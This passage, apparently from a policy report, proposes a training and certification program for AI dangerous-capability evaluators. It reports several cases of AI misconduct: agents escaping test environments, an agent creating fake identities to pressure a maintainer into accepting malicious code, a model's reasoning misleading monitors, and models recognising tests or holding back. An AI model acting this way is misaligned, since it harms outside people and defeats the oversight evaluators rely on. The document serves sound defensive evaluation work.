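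An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to detect that a test has gone wrong. A second AI that reads the model's reasoning may also miss it. Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 record, and the model's reasoning led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Someone has to check the network itself. Anthropic believes none of the four cases would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

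#### When the connection is deliberate

AISI could not have isolated the agents in a test it ran in July, because they needed the internet to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs, out of 122, in which agents acted against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

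Some of the prompts contained a mistake that led the agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain their behavior. But it is a good reason for the entry on test environments to cover more than the network connection.

### Two sample journal entries

Both entries are illustrative. Each takes a trainee about three days to study and practice, and the mentor about a day to assess.

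#### Entry 2: Checking that a test environment is isolated

The steps draw on the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company now asks of outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The trainee:

1. draws a map of every machine the model can use and every connection between them, and agrees in writing with any outside partner who is responsible for closing each route to the internet
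2. tries to reach a harmless outside address, owned by the team, from each of those machines
3. has the model look for ways out of the environment while a person watches, inside a second sealed environment
4. solves the test by the intended route, or watches a colleague do it
5. writes the limits into the prompt as instructions, such as "do not access the internet"
6. breaks one of those limits on purpose and times how long the monitor takes to end the run.

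The fifth step matters because a claim like "you have no internet access" could be false, and a model that believes it may conclude that a real company is part of the exercise. But telling a model its limits can't replace closing the connection. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

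For the assessment, the mentor prepares three environments and secretly opens a route to the internet in one or two of them. The mentor signs off if the trainee:

- finds every open route and doesn't report one that isn't there
- refuses to start the test until someone has closed the route, then repeats the whole check
- can explain what the check would miss.

A good answer to the last point is that the check finds connections somebody left open but may miss an unknown flaw in the software. OpenAI's models escaped through such a flaw, so the trainee also has to test the monitor.

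The mentor records which routes they opened, which ones the trainee found and how many attempts it took. Once qualified, the evaluator repeats the first, second and sixth steps before every evaluation, even if nothing seems to have changed since the last one.

#### Entry 4: Deciding what a low score means

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. The trainee starts with the records of a test in which the model did badly, and:

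1. reads every failed run and sorts the failures by cause
2. checks that each failed item can be solved and that the scoring accepts a correct answer
3. compares the model's results on a few items with published ones, in case the provider is running it in a degraded state
4. repeats the affected runs with a larger budget, a better harness or fewer safeguards
5. looks for signs that the model recognized the test or held back
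6. concludes that the model lacks the ability at a stated budget, that the test was too weak, or that the evidence doesn't settle it.

In this invented example, a model solves four of 40 hacking tasks, or 10 percent. The trainee sorts the 36 failures.

| Cause of failure | Tasks | Solved after a fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model refused | 9 | 5 |
| The task was broken | 5 | Removed |
| The model ran out of budget | 12 | 6 |
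| The model tried and failed | 10 | Not repeated |

The model has now solved 15 of the 35 working tasks, or 43 percent. Some runs with the larger budget were still making progress when they ended, so the trainee reports 43 percent as a minimum. The first score alone would have made the model look much less dangerous.

Developers can help with the fourth step because they know their models best. OpenAI gives outside evaluators advice on getting the strongest performance and asks them to include at least one run with Codex, its coding agent. But a developer may benefit from a low score on a dangerous ability, so the trainee also has to try a setup that the developer didn't suggest.

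The fifth step is the hardest. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is reassuring. But Apollo found signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested in 52 percent of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples. In March, METR (2026) similarly warned that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment of the model.

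The mentor assesses the trainee on three sets of records, each showing a low score whose cause is known. In the first the model is weak, in the second the tasks are broken, and in the third researchers have trained the model to perform below its ability. For the third set, the trainee may answer that the evidence is inconclusive if they can say what further test would help, but may not attribute the score to a lack of ability.

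### Who may do what

The draft program has two levels of authority. Trainees reach the first after about two months, when mentors have signed the entries on defining the claim and setting up the environment. They reach the second after completing all six entries and passing the board.

| | May do alone | May not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited authority | Rerun an approved test in an environment that a fully qualified evaluator has checked that day; draft the results | Change the network or safeguards; decide what a low score means; sign a report |
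| Full authority | Design tests, approve environments and sign reports for a named hazard, such as hacking | Approve their own environment when the model has reduced safeguards |
| Domain expert, not qualified | Write test questions and scoring guides; judge whether a model's answer would work in practice | Start a run; change any settings; sign a report |

Anyone, including the domain expert, can stop a test, because stopping by mistake wastes some computing time, while hesitating could let a model attack another company.

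Suppose a model writes a plan to shut down part of a power grid. An electrical engineer can judge whether the plan would work on real equipment, but the evaluator probably can't. The evaluator then decides whether the model had a fair chance to produce its best plan and how far the result applies to other cases. If the evaluator can't follow the engineer's reasoning, a second engineer reads the plan without seeing the first opinion. The report includes both opinions if they differ.

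### A practical board scenario

The illustrative board lasts a day. Each candidate gets the records of three tests, one at a time, with an hour for each and then 20 minutes of questions from three assessors. At least one record contains no serious problem, so a candidate can't do well just by objecting to everything.

In one of the records, a model has solved six of 50 hacking tasks, and more runs are in progress. The developer wants the report by Friday. The assessors don't mention that 18 runs ended because the model reached its token limit, or that one record shows a reply from an internet address that isn't on the list for the test.

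After half an hour, an assessor playing the developer's manager calls. The manager says the address is part of the simulation and asks the candidate to cut a draft paragraph about unfinished runs because it will confuse readers.

| | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unlisted address | Stops all the runs, saves the records, alerts the team's security lead and finds out who owns the address | Accepts the manager's explanation, or relies on the model's remark that the site is simulated |
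| The 12 percent score | Reports it as the result at this budget and asks to repeat the 18 runs | Reports that the model has little hacking ability |
| The manager's request | Keeps the paragraph, offers to remove confidential details and logs the request | Cuts the paragraph, or refuses to discuss any changes at all |
| The deadline | Says what can be ready by Friday and what can't | Promises a full report |

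The order of the answers matters too. A candidate who explains the 18 unfinished runs very well before turning to the address fails, because the model could have been attacking a real company for an hour in the meantime. The other points allow for small mistakes. Someone who forgets to log the manager's call but describes it accurately when asked would just need a reminder.

The assessors each write down a decision before discussing it. A candidate who fails one point goes back to a mentor for that task and returns with a new record.

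### Refreshers triggered by events

A fixed interval between refreshers is easy to plan, but an evaluator's knowledge may not go out of date at a steady rate. For example, AISI had judged the risk of giving earlier models internet access acceptable, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A yearly refresher would have helped only if it had come at the right time.

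In the draft program, any of these events triggers a refresher:

- a developer releases a model that can do something the team's tests weren't built for, such as working for several days without help
- somebody shows that a method the team uses gives misleading results
- a model acts outside the limits of a test, at any organization.

The team pauses the affected kind of test by the end of the next working day. Within ten working days, a fully qualified evaluator prepares a short exercise on what has changed, and everyone who runs that kind of test completes it. They regain their authority to run the test when they pass.

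The two rules would have led to different responses in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its models' escape on July 21. Under the event rule, the team would have paused its hacking tests by July 22 and finished retraining by August 4. With a refresher every January, it would have carried on testing and covered the escape more than five months later. The agents in AISI's test started acting against real people on July 25, so a pause of even a few days could have mattered, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, nearly as fast as the event rule would require.

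The event rule also has a weakness, because someone has to decide whether an event has happened, and a busy team could call every new model a minor update. So one evaluator, rotating monthly, reviews new models, methods and incidents every Monday and writes down a reason for each decision not to trigger a refresher. If six months pass without a trigger, everyone takes a refresher anyway. Some triggers will be false alarms, and each will take the team about a day of training and delay some tests.

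### What it would cost a team of ten

This estimate includes everybody's time, including that of outside mentors and assessors, but not computing. It makes the following assumptions.

- Each evaluator works 220 days a year, so the team has 2,200 staff days.
- Each of the six entries takes a trainee three days and a mentor one day. One in three assessments has to be repeated, which costs each of them another day.
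- A board takes up a day for the candidate and three assessors. One candidate in five has to repeat it.
- Six events a year trigger a refresher. Each takes two days to prepare and one day for each of the ten evaluators.
- After the first year, two people leave and two new ones qualify each year.

| Staff days | First year | Later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and updating the journal and practice environments | 60 | 20 |
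| Trainees' study, practice and repeats | 200 | 40 |
| Mentors' assessments | 80 | 16 |
| Boards | 48 | 10 |
| Refreshers | 72 | 72 |
| Records and spot checks | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 480 | 178 |
| Share of the team's time | 22% | 8% |

According to Bot Mutiny's account, METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 140 staff days. The first year of the program would therefore take about as much staff time as three and a half such assessments, and each later year somewhat more than one.

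Refreshers take the most time in later years and are the hardest item to predict. With 12 triggers a year instead of six, the total would rise to 250 days, or 11 percent of the team's time.

A team of three would face much of the same first-year cost and might not be able to afford it. AISI summarizes French guidance that recommends evaluators with limited resources first ask whether a result would matter for a decision. A small team could apply this by qualifying people for one hazard and borrowing another organization's journal. It shouldn't drop the journal's entry on isolation, because an isolation mistake can harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

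### How the program could fail

#### Routine sign-offs

Mentors who are busy or friendly with a trainee may sign off without looking closely. Anthropic had a similar problem when it used automated monitors to find flawed training environments for its models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The mentors' records would help reveal this. The cost estimate assumes that trainees fail a third of their first assessments. If that is right and the results are independent, the chance that a mentor would pass 12 in a row is:

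(2/3)¹² ≈ 0.8 percent

A record like that triggers a review. A second mentor repeats one in ten of all assessments, using newly opened routes or new test records. If trainees who passed easily the first time now miss an open connection, the original sign-offs weren't reliable.

#### Teaching to the board

If last year's board included an unlisted internet address, this year's trainees will look for one. They may get very good at finding it but miss other problems.

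The organizers can guard against candidates learning the exam by keeping the final items separate from the practice items, as evaluators do when they test models. Each board uses at least one record that no mentor has seen. Candidates who do well on old kinds of problems but badly on new ones have probably been learning the exam. Another sign would be more false alarms on records that contain no serious problem.

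#### Assessors trained by the developers they judge

Assessors who have worked for a developer or learned from one may find its explanations convincing because they were taught to think the same way. Funding from the developer can add to the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

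Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but a rule about ownership doesn't cover friendships. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but readers still can't tell whether they affected its judgment.

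The draft program bars assessors from any case involving a company that has employed, paid or trained them in the past two years. It also tests them for bias once a year by having every assessor mark the same candidate's answers to a made-up record. Half are told that the model came from a developer they have ties to, and half that it came from a different company. If the first group is consistently more willing to accept the developer's explanation, the program has a bias problem that its conflict-of-interest forms didn't catch. With only a few assessors, one year's results could easily be chance, so several organizations would need to run the test together.
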